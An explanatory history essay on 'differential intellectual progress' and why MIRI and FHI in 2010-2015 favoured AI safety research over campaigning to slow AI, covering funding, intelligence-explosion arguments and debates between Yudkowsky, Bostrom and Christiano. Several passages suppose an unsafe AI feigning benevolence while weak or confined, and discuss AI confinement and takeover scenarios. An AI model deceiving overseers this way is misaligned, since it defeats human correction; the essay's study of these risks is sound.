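# Differential intellectual progress: why early AI-risk groups chose safety research over slowing AI

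## Who was worried about AI in 2010, and what could they do about it?

Differential intellectual progress is a strategy for handling dangerous technology by advancing the thinking that lowers its risk ahead of the thinking that raises it. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, a small Californian non-profit, described it under that name in 2012. Between 2010 and 2015 it became the working policy of the few groups that worried about advanced AI. They would support safety research, philosophy and the study of how AI might develop, but would not campaign to slow AI down.

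The people worried about AI in 2010 were thinking of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. No such AI existed, and most computer scientists thought it too remote to plan for. The people who did plan for it worked mainly at two institutes, one near San Francisco and one in Oxford.

### Two small institutes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist without a university degree, founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. (It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, since 2013.) For years it did little except fund Yudkowsky's research. By 2010 it also hosted visiting students, ran the online rationality forum Less Wrong, and held an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, which drew about 1,000 people. Its *Strategic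 Plan* (2011) described the institute as the only organisation dedicated to reducing catastrophic risks from AI.

The Institute took in $914,898 in 2010 and spent $644,669, according to the tax data in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. Most of the income came from donations, and a handful of people had long given most of that money. In 2007 three donors, including the PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel, gave a total of $323,000, according to *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), a prospective donor's review of the Institute's filings. (SIAI was the Institute's abbreviation at the time.) In 2009 the Institute lost $118,803 to theft, nearly a fifth of that year's revenue.

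The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had the prestige of Oxford but much the same budget. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it there in 2005, after the IT entrepreneur James Martin gave the university more than £70 million. According to Ough's *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), Bostrom received only a small part of that, enough to employ a few people for three years. Anders Sandberg, who worked at FHI from 2006 until it closed, remembers three salaried researchers besides the director. In his history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), he writes that they felt they had to produce papers other academics would recognise, sometimes on less relevant topics, to keep the institute funded. Many of the early papers concerned the ethics of human enhancement. Bostrom had written about superintelligent machines since the 1990s, but AI became a core subject at FHI only from about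 2010. He had begun a book on existential risks, those that could wipe out humanity or permanently wreck its future, and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest.

The two groups knew each other well. Bostrom, Sandberg and Yudkowsky had all belonged to the same 1990s mailing list for transhumanists, people who hope to improve human bodies and minds through technology. Less Wrong grew out of a blog that FHI had helped start.

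*SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* (Sotala, 2011) compares the finances of the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). FHI had about $711,000 in the year to September 2009. The Singularity Institute had $628,000 in 2009 and had paid salaries to three people. Together they had about $1.3 million and well under a dozen salaried people, and FHI spent much of its money on subjects other than AI.

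Sotala also counted publications. The Singularity Institute listed 15 papers for 2008 to 2010, which other writers had cited once in total. FHI highlighted 22 journal articles with 59 citations, 39 of them to a single article on cognitive enhancement. Sotala warned against reading much into citation counts for such new papers, but outsiders who had not counted citations also had a low opinion of the Institute's research. A reader who questioned the Institute's new director about its "perceived and actual lack of rigor" claimed that essentially no academics believed it was doing high-quality research. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2010) thought the risks of AI deserved serious discussion and regretted that many people laughed them off, but it did not think the Institute was a good place to donate. In an interview with GiveWell (2011), the Institute's side pointed to its backers. One was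 the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal and had found none. The interviewer still saw little that he would call impressive.

### What they believed

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine clever enough to design machines could design a better one, which could design a better one still, until human intelligence was far behind. He called this an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues based the Institute's case on this idea in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), though they admitted that the speed of such an explosion was hard to estimate. Every improvement makes the AI a better AI researcher, but the easiest improvements come first, so later ones are harder to find.

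Whether an AI that improves itself stalls or keeps going depends on how much each gain helps it find the next. Suppose an AI makes itself 10 per cent more able, which lets it find a further 5 per cent, then 2.5, and so on. It stalls a little over 20 per cent above where it started. If each gain instead leads to another just as large, the AI keeps improving, and the gains come closer and closer together because a more able AI also does research faster.

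Yudkowsky and colleagues expected something like the runaway case. They thought, along with most of the AI field, that the obstacle to powerful AI was a lack of new software ideas, not hardware. By the time somebody had those ideas, there might be enough cheap computers to run many fast copies of the AI. They also pointed out that humans are the first species able to build a technological civilisation, and possibly the dumbest that could, which leaves a lot of room for greater intelligence. I don't think either point settles the matter, since AI could have the potential to far exceed human intelligence and still take a long time to do so.

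 The economist Robin Hanson, an FHI research associate who debated Yudkowsky on the subject in 2008, expected a much slower and more gradual change.

Yudkowsky and colleagues expected such a machine to be indifferent to people, not resentful like the robots of science fiction. People need energy and materials to stay alive, and an AI might use those for something else. The best-known illustration is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser. Somebody asks an AI to raise the output of a paperclip factory, and the AI improves itself to serve that goal and ends up turning first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. Almost any other goal could replace paperclips in the example, because more energy and material help with almost any goal. The argument assumes that the AI pursues its goal without limit. In 2010 the case for expecting this was theoretical, since no system was anywhere near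 capable enough to test it.

If an intelligence explosion is fast and most goals are dangerous, engineers can't rely on trial and error, as they usually do when a bridge falls down and they build a better one. Yudkowsky had argued as early as 2001 that humanity might get no second chance with AI, so nobody could run a series of intelligence explosions and see which turned out well. Testing an AI beforehand would be of limited help, because an unsafe AI would have a reason to act benevolent while it was weak enough for people to destroy. People who accepted this argument were therefore convinced that the first superhuman AI had to be safe. The argument depends heavily on the explosion being fast. In the gradual transition that Hanson expected, people would have more time to learn from early failures.

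### How AI looked to the people building it

Few AI researchers shared these worries, and some of the best known had considered them. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun. The two chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the group was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. The group suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were.

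Earlier forecasts had given people reason to be sceptical. In the 1950s Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took about forty. Good guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which meant it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation, collected both forecasts. After such disappointments the field went through lean periods called "AI winters", and Ough says the last of these only began to ease in the early 2010s.

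The machines of 2010 also didn't look like the beginnings of a general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it could only play chess, and computers still struggled to identify what was in an ordinary photograph. In a talk about five years after the panel, *Intelligence Explosion*, its other chair, Bart Selman, recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and that the warnings, which came from outside AI, had struck its members as alarmist. By the time of the talk, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work. The results that changed their minds came largely from 2012 onwards, with deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data.

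Yudkowsky and colleagues conceded that nobody, including themselves, knew how to build AGI. They argued only that nobody could rule out AGI being built within a few decades.

### Capabilities, safety and Friendly AI

The strategy depends on distinguishing capabilities research from safety research. Capabilities research makes AI systems more able, whatever their goals, for example by getting a chess program to look further ahead. Safety research is meant to make advanced AI do what people want or avoid catastrophe. Yudkowsky and colleagues used Deep Blue to show what that might involve. Nobody could have proved by inspecting the machine that it would beat Kasparov, but an inspector might have established that it was searching for winning positions rather than losing ones. Finding a way to make the same check on a far more able machine would be safety research.

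The Singularity Institute ultimately wanted what it called Friendly AI, an AI whose beneficial goals stay stable while it improves itself. The standard example is Gandhi, who does not want to kill people and so would refuse a pill that he knows would make him want to kill. An AI with good goals should likewise refuse changes to its own code that would spoil those goals, provided it can foresee what the changes will do. This requires very reliable foresight, because the AI might make a million changes one after another and must avoid even one catastrophic change.

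Researchers would also have to decide which goals to give an AI. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought human values were too complicated to write down as a list. They also did not want to fix an AI's values permanently, because an AI with the values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. They suggested designing an AI that would learn what people value, and what people would value if they knew more and had thought for longer.

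The Institute itself had not always kept safety work separate from capabilities work. Ben Goertzel, its director of research for part of 2008 to 2010, organised conferences for people trying to build AGI, and Sotala notes that the Institute gave the initial funding to OpenCog, an AGI project. By 2011 Goertzel had left and the Institute had largely stopped such work.

### What could they do?

People who accepted all this had several courses open to them, and most had been under discussion for a decade:

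- Give up the technology. Bill Joy, co-founder of Sun Microsystems, proposed in *Wired* magazine in 2000 that humanity relinquish its most dangerous technologies, with robotics among them.
- Regulate it, through national laws or a treaty restricting what anyone may build.
- Confine it, for instance by building an "oracle" that can answer questions and do nothing else.
- Build a safe one first, so that the first superhuman AI is a Friendly one.
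- Do research and recruit: work on the theory, study how AI might develop, and bring in more people and money to do the same.

Yudkowsky and colleagues gave Joy's proposal two short paragraphs. They objected that well-designed AI could bring enormous benefits and that a restrictive treaty would be hard to enforce. Their primary approach at the Institute was Friendly AI. The Institute was too small to do all the necessary research, so they hoped to "get the ball rolling" for others. They favoured work whose benefits would compound over time, such as the theory of stable goals and better models of AI risk. They also listed international cooperation to avoid an AI arms race as a research topic.

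The Institute's plan the following year had the same emphasis. Its staff meant to solve open problems in Friendly AI theory and look for researchers at universities and mathematics competitions. If annual donations rose by $500,000, they would hire two more full-time researchers, run a two-week summer programme for gifted young mathematicians and programmers, offer large prizes for solving important problems, host professors on sabbatical and hold workshops. They thought that AI might kill everyone, but they preferred building a safe AI and recruiting researchers to trying to stop the dangerous kind.

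## What does differential intellectual progress mean?

Muehlhauser and Salamon based differential intellectual progress on a proposal that Bostrom had made ten years earlier about technology in general.

### Bostrom's proposal for technology

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential risks*, called his proposal differential technological development. He was at Yale at the time and had not yet founded FHI.

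Bostrom started from the premise that probably nobody can prevent the development of a technology that is feasible and could make a lot of money, because the world has many independent powers and not much surveillance. A ban that some people violate may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but not for microscopic robots that copy themselves, which worried him a great deal, because a single violator could destroy the biosphere.

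People have some power over how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps over their order. Bostrom wanted them to use that power to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", above all those that make other technologies less hazardous. In biotechnology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

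The order in which technologies are invented can matter even if they all get invented eventually. In a later book chapter, *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg imagines a world in which people discovered vaccines before they began long sea voyages. He sees no strong reason why history could not have gone that way, and it would have spared the Americas massive pandemics. He also imagines space rockets arriving before nuclear weapons, in which case some people might have been living beyond Earth by the time anyone could fight a nuclear war.

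Bostrom named superintelligence as a technology especially worth promoting, because it could advise on policy and help people build defences against dangerous nanotechnology faster. He knew it would bring its own dangers, but he thought people would have to face those eventually anyway, so it was better to have the benefits early.

The Singularity Institute later used much the same principle to argue that safety work had to come before AI. The two conclusions differ because they rest on different views of what a delay would achieve. Waiting only leaves people exposed to other risks for longer if AI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives, but it makes AI safer if people can use the time to learn how to make it safe. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as an example of Bostrom's principle.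 He wonders how far people's classifications just follow current public worries. In 2002, the public worried more about nanotechnology than about AI.

### Why Muehlhauser and Salamon widened it

Muehlhauser and Salamon discussed the idea in "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", a chapter they wrote for Springer's academic collection *Singularity Hypotheses*. A preprint was online by 31 March 2012, according to Muehlhauser's notice, *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'*.

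They agreed with Bostrom's recommendation but thought it too narrow for AI. A good outcome from an intelligence explosion also seemed to depend on solving certain problems in decision theory and value theory before anyone built the first AI. Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Value theory is the study of what is good or worth wanting, and it bears on which goals to give an AI. Neither is a technology, but a philosopher who worked out how to weigh conflicting human values might still have made it easier to build a Friendly AI.

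They therefore recommended differential intellectual progress, which they defined as "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress". Differential technological development is a special case of this. For AI, it meant that progress on the scientific, philosophical and technological problems of safety should outpace progress on capabilities, so that people would develop safe superhuman AI before superhuman AI with arbitrary goals.

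Other writers have stretched the idea further. The essayist Brian Tomasik, for instance, used the term for speeding up social science and cosmopolitanism relative to technology as a whole. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies existential risk, suggests saying just "differential progress" when the change is not mainly intellectual, such as the adoption of democracy in a country where people already know what it is.

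### Retarding and prioritising

Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted safety research to "outpace" capabilities research, but what they needed was for it to finish first. Suppose the remaining safety work amounts to *S* and researchers get through *s* of it each year, while the remaining work on AGI amounts to *C* and researchers get through *c* of that each year. Safety research finishes first if

*S*/*s* < *C*/*c*.

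If *S* is much larger than *C*, safety research can move faster than capabilities research and still finish too late, whereas if *S* is small, it can move more slowly and still finish in time.

Raising *s* or lowering *c* can make the inequality true. Bostrom called for both, since his definition includes retarding as well as accelerating. He was serious about retarding. Elsewhere in the 2002 paper, he thought that if some countries refused to restrict self-replicating nanotechnology before defences against it were ready, other countries should try persuasion and pressure, and be willing to use force as a last resort.

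Muehlhauser and Salamon's word "prioritizing" is weaker. A donor who gives everything to safety research and never interferes with an AI laboratory and a campaigner who gets the laboratory to slow down have both prioritised risk-reducing progress. Convergence Analysis counts slowing risky developments as part of the concept. One reader of its essay objected that it was strange to call slowing something down "progress", and the author agreed that "development" would have been a better word.

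Bostrom kept both halves of his principle when he restated it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The new version begins "Retard the development of dangerous and harmful technologies", especially those that raise existential risk. It also calls for speeding up helpful technologies, especially those that reduce existential risks from nature or other technologies. The 2002 definition mentioned neither nature nor existential risk, although existential risk was the paper's main subject. The new version also replaced the "implementation" of technologies with their "development", which starts earlier. A university seminar guide to the book, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, includes slowing the development of machine superintelligence among the policies that decision-makers might consider.

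None of the three definitions rules out slowing AI, and two of them include advice to slow dangerous technologies. The Singularity Institute therefore needed further arguments to justify working on safety alone.

### Why count progress in AI as a risk?

Applying any of these definitions requires deciding which research raises risk and which lowers it. The Less Wrong wiki classed most AGI research as risk-increasing, because building an unfriendly AI requires only knowing how to build an AGI, while building a Friendly AI also requires a theory of how to make it friendly.

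A Friendly AI requires both AGI and a theory of how to make it safe, while an unfriendly AI requires only AGI. An advance that brings AGI closer without advancing the safety theory leaves researchers less time to find that theory. The editors concluded that such advances increase risk, at least unless people combine them with work on safety.

The argument assumes that an AGI built without a safety theory would probably be dangerous, which most AI researchers of the time did not believe. It also assumes that people can work out the safety theory without first making progress towards AGI. If they need to see roughly what an AGI looks like before they can make it safe, then some capabilities research brings both safe and unsafe AGI closer, and could raise or lower the risk. Other dangers matter too. In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence early because he was comparing it with nanotechnology,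 and the asymmetry is no help in making that comparison.

The wiki's editors listed four kinds of risk-increasing progress:

- more computing power
- more efficient algorithms
- larger datasets
- advances in neuroscience, which might reveal algorithms that the brain uses

They listed three kinds of risk-reducing progress:

- computer security, so that an AGI can't grow more powerful by taking over badly protected computers on the internet
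- confinement, which means isolating an AGI physically or building in mechanisms that shut parts of it down
- research on giving an AGI friendly goals

Computing power is the most convincing of the risk-increasing entries. With enough of it, somebody might build an AGI by brute force without understanding how it works. Faster computers help much less with safety research that consists mainly of mathematics and philosophy, as the Institute's did.

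The case against larger datasets is weaker. Yudkowsky and colleagues hoped for an AI that would learn what people value, which would presumably require a lot of information about people. Neuroscience might help researchers understand human values as well as human intelligence, and the wiki's examples include brain implants that restored memory in animals. The heading "More efficient algorithms" is broad enough to cover much of computer science, including methods for checking whether software does what programmers intended.

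The risk-reducing entries have problems too. People who study how to defend computers also discover new ways of attacking them, so security research helps only if defenders make better use of it than attackers do. Confinement makes an AI less dangerous, but a laboratory that trusted its confinement might run an AI it would otherwise have left off. That trust could be misplaced, since an unsafe AI would have a reason to behave well while confined. Work on friendly goals clearly belongs on the list, although the editors admitted that nobody yet had a precise method for it. Decision theory is missing, even though it was one of Muehlhauser and Salamon's two reasons for widening Bostrom's idea.

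Nielsen ran into the same difficulty with other technologies. Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield looks defensive, but many analysts thought it would make the United States more likely to strike first, because the country would have less to fear from retaliation. Some people have told Nielsen that brain-computer interfaces are "obviously" defensive, and others that they are "obviously" offensive. He thinks existing technologies, such as flame-retardant building materials, are often easy to classify, but the long-run effects of new technologies, where the principle is mainly supposed to help, are much harder to classify.

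There is less doubt about research at the extremes. A proof about which goals stay stable under self-modification is much more useful for safety than a faster chip. The Institute did mostly work like the proof, so it could follow the principle without deciding whether neuroscience was good or bad.

### Why not speed up everything?

In his 2014 essay "On Progress and Prosperity", Paul Christiano, then a graduate student in computer science, answered a common objection to differential intellectual progress. The objection is that science and economic growth have made people healthier, richer and better at coping with trouble, so anyone who wants to help the future should perhaps just speed them up. Christiano had heard this argument from academics, philanthropists and engineers, and he thought it was right about the next hundred years and perhaps the next five hundred. He disagreed about the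 time after that, which he cared about because he gave the welfare of future people nearly as much weight as that of people alive now.

Better technology improves life when people have it and helps them develop still better technology later. That is enough to explain why progress and well-being have gone together in the past. But growth must eventually end. Even a hundredth of today's growth rate could not continue for a hundredth of the sun's remaining life. People in the distant future will therefore live in what Christiano called a "saturated" world, where progress has ended, and it will matter little to them whether their ancestors reached it a century sooner.

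Christiano imagined replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. People living in the following hundred years would be much better off, but in the long run the same things would happen, just a hundred years earlier.

Christiano thought a world with faster progress would not cope better with its problems, because people themselves create almost all the problems that could permanently change the human future. If solutions arrive a hundred years early, so do engineered diseases and dangerous machines. He therefore considered differential progress, or how fast people learn to solve such problems relative to how fast they learn to create them, an order of magnitude more important than progress in general.

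Christiano stressed that the argument was not specific to AI and that he could have made it in 1500. When he applied it to AI, he concluded that faster AI would hugely benefit his own generation, but that understanding where AI was heading was probably more important. He expected this understanding to affect the world much less than faster AI would, but a larger share of its effect would go towards preventing a bad outcome. He found the conclusion painful, since slower growth would hurt people alive today and their children.

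One commenter objected that the timing of some threats, such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and visitors from another planet, doesn't depend on whether humanity is ready. A more advanced civilisation has a better chance against such threats, so faster progress of every sort would help.

Christiano replied that he put all these threats together at less than 0.01 per cent a year. The commenter answered that this was not small, because over a thousand years it comes to about 10 per cent. Christiano agreed that the risk adds up over time but pointed out that speeding up progress doesn't remove all of it. Suppose the yearly risk is *p* and civilisation needs *T* more years of progress before it is safe from such disasters. The total risk is roughly *pT*. Speeding progress up by one year lowers the total to *p*(*T* − 1), a reduction of *p*, which is 0.01 per cent or less however large *T* is. Preparing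 directly for asteroids and volcanoes should also be a better use of money than speeding up the whole economy, since the world spends so little on such preparation.

The commenter more or less accepted the calculation but had another objection. He thought there were examples of people speeding progress up, but he knew of none where people had deliberately improved its direction. Christiano believed that research on institutions and human decision-making had already had some successes. Christiano's argument is weakest on this point. It gives anyone who cares about the distant future a good reason to care about the direction of progress, but it can't show that a small group can change that direction.

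Another reader observed that if the saturated world is extremely good, reaching it a year earlier adds a year of it. Christiano agreed in principle, but thought the gain was a tiny fraction of the whole and that changing the probability of having a long future at all mattered far more.

### An illustration with numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a complete theory of AI safety needs 400 researcher-years of work and 10 researchers are working on it, so they will finish in 40 years. If AGI arrives in year 30, the researchers will have done three quarters of the work, and the people who build the AGI won't know how to make it safe.

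If the group doubles its staff to 20 at the start, it finishes in year 20 with ten years to spare. Four extra people would be enough, since 14 researchers need a little under 29 years. Without hiring anybody, the group would have to delay AGI until after year 40. Thirty years' worth of capabilities research would then have to take more than forty years, which means slowing AI by more than a quarter.

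If both kinds of research speed up equally, as in Christiano's argument, they still finish in the same order. At double speed, AGI arrives in year 15 and the theory is ready in year 20.

Hiring helps less when some of the work has to be done in sequence, because each step depends on the result of the one before. Yudkowsky thought safety research was more like this than capabilities research. Suppose the sequence takes 35 years however many people join. Even a thousand researchers will then finish five years too late, and only delaying AGI can help. Hiring can still reduce the delay needed. With 10 researchers, AGI has to wait until after year 40, but with 12 it only has to wait until after year 35, which slowing AI by a little more than a seventh would achieve.

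Hiring can also fail because safety research helps the people building AGI. Suppose the ten extra researchers publish results that capabilities researchers find useful, and AGI arrives in year 19 instead of year 30. The theory is still not ready until year 20, so by doubling its staff the group has made unsafe AGI arrive 11 years earlier. If the results had helped capabilities researchers less, and AGI had arrived after year 20, the theory would have been ready in time.

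| Case | Safety theory ready | AGI arrives | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 researchers | Year 40 | Year 30 | No |
| 20 researchers | Year 20 | Year 30 | Yes |
| 10 researchers, AI slowed by more than a quarter | Year 40 | After year 40 | Yes |
| 10 researchers, all research twice as fast | Year 20 | Year 15 | No |
| Any number of researchers, 35 years of serial steps | Year 35 at the earliest | Year 30 | No |
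| 20 researchers whose results speed up AI | Year 20 | Year 19 | No |

The example treats safety as all or nothing, although three quarters of a theory might still be useful. It also assumes a known date for AGI and a known amount of work for a safety theory, and in 2012 nobody knew either. With an uncertain date, doubling the staff from 10 to 20 changes the outcome only if AGI arrives between year 20, when the larger group would finish, and year 40, when the smaller one would. Someone who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of AGI arriving in that window should expect the extra staff to raise the chance of success by 30 percentage points, as long as their work does not bring AGI closer.

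## Why did its authors not campaign to slow AI?

Slowing AI would have helped in every failing case in the table above, because it would have given safety researchers more years to finish. The people who favoured differential intellectual progress did not campaign for a slowdown, and they explained why in a few passages written between 2006 and 2014, some only a sentence long.

### Would anyone keep a treaty?

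In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues explained their objection to a treaty in one sentence. They thought it would be "difficult to enforce" because of AI's benefits, such as cures for diseases, and the advantage AI would give its owners over their competitors. They didn't look at how any existing treaty had fared or what inspectors would need to find.

The reasoning is presumably that every country might prefer a world where nobody builds AGI to one where everybody races to build it, but each would do best if it broke the ban while the others kept it. However, a government gains from cheating only if its leaders think they can control what they build, rather than expecting it to kill their own citizens. So the difficulty of enforcing a treaty depends partly on how many governments believe in the danger, and in 2010 hardly any had heard of it.

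Whether a slowdown could be enforced also depends on what building an AGI requires. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought that the main obstacle was a lack of software ideas and that computers would be plentiful. If so, enforcement looks close to hopeless, since inspectors can find a uranium enrichment plant much more easily than a few programmers with a new idea. If AGI turned out to need enormous computing centres, a slowdown would be much easier to enforce. Yudkowsky and colleagues didn't connect their view about software to the difficulty of enforcement, though doing so would have given them a better argument than the one they made.

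The benefits of AI are also a reason not to want a ban, even an enforceable one. They are a weaker reason against a delay. A treaty that delayed AGI by twenty years would delay the cures and the wealth by as long. That would be terrible for people who died in the meantime but, on Christiano's argument about the distant future, would matter little in the long run.

Yudkowsky and colleagues hadn't entirely given up on governments. They were interested in international cooperation because they feared that the most reckless competitor might win an arms race. They cited a 2009 conference paper in which Shulman compared the problem to arms control.

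### Unanimous, majoritarian and local strategies

The longest argument is older. Yudkowsky (2008) made it in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter for an Oxford University Press collection that he had drafted by August 2006. He sorted strategies for reducing risk by how many people have to cooperate:

- A unanimous strategy needs everyone, so one person or small group can defeat it.
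- A majoritarian strategy needs most members of some large group, such as a country's voters or the world's governments.
- A local strategy needs only enough talent, determination and money in one place to complete a particular task.

He thought that speeding up a good technology was a local strategy, that slowing a dangerous one was "a difficult majoritarian strategy", and that halting it usually required "an impossible unanimous strategy".

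He gave general evidence that majoritarian strategies are difficult. A political movement takes decades to build and depends on luck and on how willing the public already is to listen. Some movements have succeeded, but far more have failed, and history books mostly leave those out. He advised anyone unwilling to spend their whole life on such a movement not to bother, and added that one life wouldn't be enough. He thought raising a hundred million dollars was hard, but vastly easier than changing politics across the world.

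He compared building AIs to dealing cards from a deck to explain why everybody would have to take part in a halt. If people keep dealing, they eventually turn over the ace of clubs, which stands for a catastrophe. Suppose every project to build a superhuman AI has a 1 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe and nothing stops people from starting another. The chance of a catastrophe is 63 per cent after 100 projects and over 99 per cent after 500. Slowing down only delays the catastrophe, unless somebody uses the time to remove the risk.

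Yudkowsky hoped that one Friendly AI could prevent later AIs from doing harm. He expected a first-mover effect, in which the future depends mainly on whichever mind first crosses some threshold of intelligence, such as being able to keep improving itself. Researchers would therefore need to succeed only once, but they would have to do it on the first try and before anyone less careful built an AI. He called this a technical challenge of extreme difficulty.

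He admitted that sharp jumps in intelligence might not happen, in which case one bad AI might do only limited damage and a majoritarian strategy could work. Governments could, for example, make researchers report publicly how they planned to keep their AIs friendly, or penalise those whose AIs caused harm. He preferred to prepare for a sharp jump because the technical work would still be useful if none occurred, whereas a plan designed for slow-growing AIs would fail catastrophically if one did.

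The argument makes local action look easier than it was, because it compares raising a hundred million dollars, which is one step towards building a Friendly AI, with the whole task of changing world politics. A fair comparison would set changing world politics against solving an extremely difficult technical problem before Google does. In *SIAI CV critique*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard doubted that the Singularity Institute could beat Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense and the Japanese government. Even if it did, he expected the US government to take over the project and threaten the staff with prison if they carried on.

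The Institute's partial answer was that somebody else could use its theory. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), the Institute's side accepted that a Friendly AI project need not be "in MIRI's basement", so long as the people running it were far more concerned about safety than any existing AI project. That would take some persuasion, yet the Institute said it was gathering people to do research rather than to influence others.

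Slowing AI is also easier than halting it, as Yudkowsky's own classification implies. In the earlier example, AGI arrives in year 30 and ten safety researchers finish their theory in year 40. Suppose the countries responsible for 60 per cent of capabilities research halve it and everyone else ignores them. Total research falls by 30 per cent, AGI arrives in about year 43, and the safety theory is ready in time. This assumes that researchers everywhere build on one another's published results, so that less work in one country slows the others. The cut would barely delay AGI if a secretive project outside the agreement were already far ahead.

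### Would a delay only postpone the danger?

Muehlhauser was running the Institute by the time he and Bostrom wrote *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), a seven-page article for *Think*, a philosophy journal for general readers. They considered whether people could keep a dangerous AI confined, for instance by cutting it off from the internet, but doubted that humans could outwit a superhuman AI. They added that confinement "may only delay AI risk without preventing it", because if one team has built such an AI, other teams are probably close behind and may be less cautious. Governments might also race to be the first to have one.

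Muehlhauser and Bostrom were writing about an AI that already exists, but their reasoning also applies to a laboratory that decides not to build one. It applies to a laboratory that builds a Friendly AI too, since other teams are still close behind. The Friendly AI solves the problem only if it can stop those teams or protect people from what they build. Muehlhauser and Bostrom therefore needed something like Yudkowsky's first-mover effect to show that Friendly AI was better than restraint, and a reader who doubts that effect has no reason to accept their conclusion.

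The word "only" is also too dismissive, because a delay helps a lot if safety researchers need ten more years, though it helps very little if nobody is working on safety.

Muehlhauser and Bostrom did not rule out slowing some kinds of research. They wanted strategy researchers to study, among other questions, how to get governments and companies to move money from risk-increasing technologies to risk-reducing ones. That would slow the risk-increasing technologies, but they did not explain how to do it in the article.

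In *Superintelligence*, also from 2014, Bostrom made a broader claim, which he called the technological completion conjecture. Unless people effectively stop developing science and technology, they will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could give them. Since "eventually" could mean 2040 or 2400, the conjecture doesn't show that slowing AI is pointless. Bostrom must have thought timing mattered, because the principle he recommended in the same book starts with slowing dangerous technologies. The conjecture is a better argument against Joy's proposal to give up a technology forever.

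Some people also feared that slowing AI would create a hardware overhang, in which computers keep improving while AI research stands still, making the eventual breakthrough more sudden. Others feared that a public campaign would provoke a backlash. The researcher Katja Grace disputed many such reasons in 2022, after the question had become more urgent.

### Yudkowsky's case for slower growth

None of this shows that slower AI would have been bad. On 12 June 2013 Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, suggested that it would have been good, even if the whole economy had to slow down with it. (FAI stands for Friendly AI.)

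He had grown up believing that economic growth was one of the best things in the world, and he still thought so for any future without an intelligence explosion. But he expected the future to depend on a race between Friendly and unfriendly AI, and he thought growth favoured unfriendly AI because safety research is more serial. People could build an unfriendly AI from many pieces developed separately, but a Friendly AI would need a long series of mathematical insights, each depending on earlier ones. A richer world can afford more researchers, who can develop more pieces at once, but they can't get through the series much faster. A richer world also has more computing power, which benefits unfriendly AI more. Grace (2013) summarised his reasoning similarly in *Economic growth and parallelization of work*.

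He therefore preferred a world where unfriendly AI was due in 2055 to one where it was due in 2035. He had even thought, half-jokingly, of looking for investments that would pay off if the developed world stagnated indefinitely. He had ideas for raising economic growth, such as a national network of robotic electric cars, and had considered collecting them in a post called "The Nice Things We Can't Have". He was reluctant to write it because, although it would almost certainly have no effect, any effect might make everyone worse off.

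Yudkowsky anticipated the reply that growth also gives Friendly AI more money and more geniuses. It gives the rest of AI more of both too, and he thought the rest of AI could make better use of them.

He later added a note saying that he was not proposing to slow the economy deliberately. Any such attempt would probably have a very small effect, and many ways of doing it would be risky. He was asking whether a good person who happened to get a chance to help growth should take it or avoid it.

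### Objections from the comments

Christiano was unconvinced. He thought the argument needed five things to be true:

1. The future depends above all on whether people build a Friendly or an unfriendly AI.
2. They will build it quite soon, and the relevant work has already begun.
3. The outcome depends mainly on having a theory of how an AI's goals stay stable.
4. The main difficulty in finding that theory, compared with building unfriendly AI, is that the work is serial.
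5. One per cent more economic activity this year noticeably changes how much AI work people do in parallel.

He gave each of the five claims no more than an even chance of being true, and all five together less than 1 per cent. If all five were true, he guessed, raising productivity by 1 per cent for a year might make the future 0.002 per cent worse. After allowing for the chance that they were not all true, his estimate fell to 0.00002 per cent. He thought that growth improved the future by several orders of magnitude more than this through lowering the risk of war alone.

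Yudkowsky replied that anyone can make an event look improbable by splitting it into enough steps. Someone could have done this to the Moon landing by listing steps that turned out to be unnecessary and ignoring other ways of getting there. He gave odds of between 5 and 10 to 1 on the first claim, 2 to 4 to 1 on the third and fourth combined, and at least 10 to 1 on the fifth. He thought the second was irrelevant, since even 80 years might not be enough. Multiplying his odds together gives the argument roughly a half to two-thirds chance of being right, compared with Christiano's 1 per cent.

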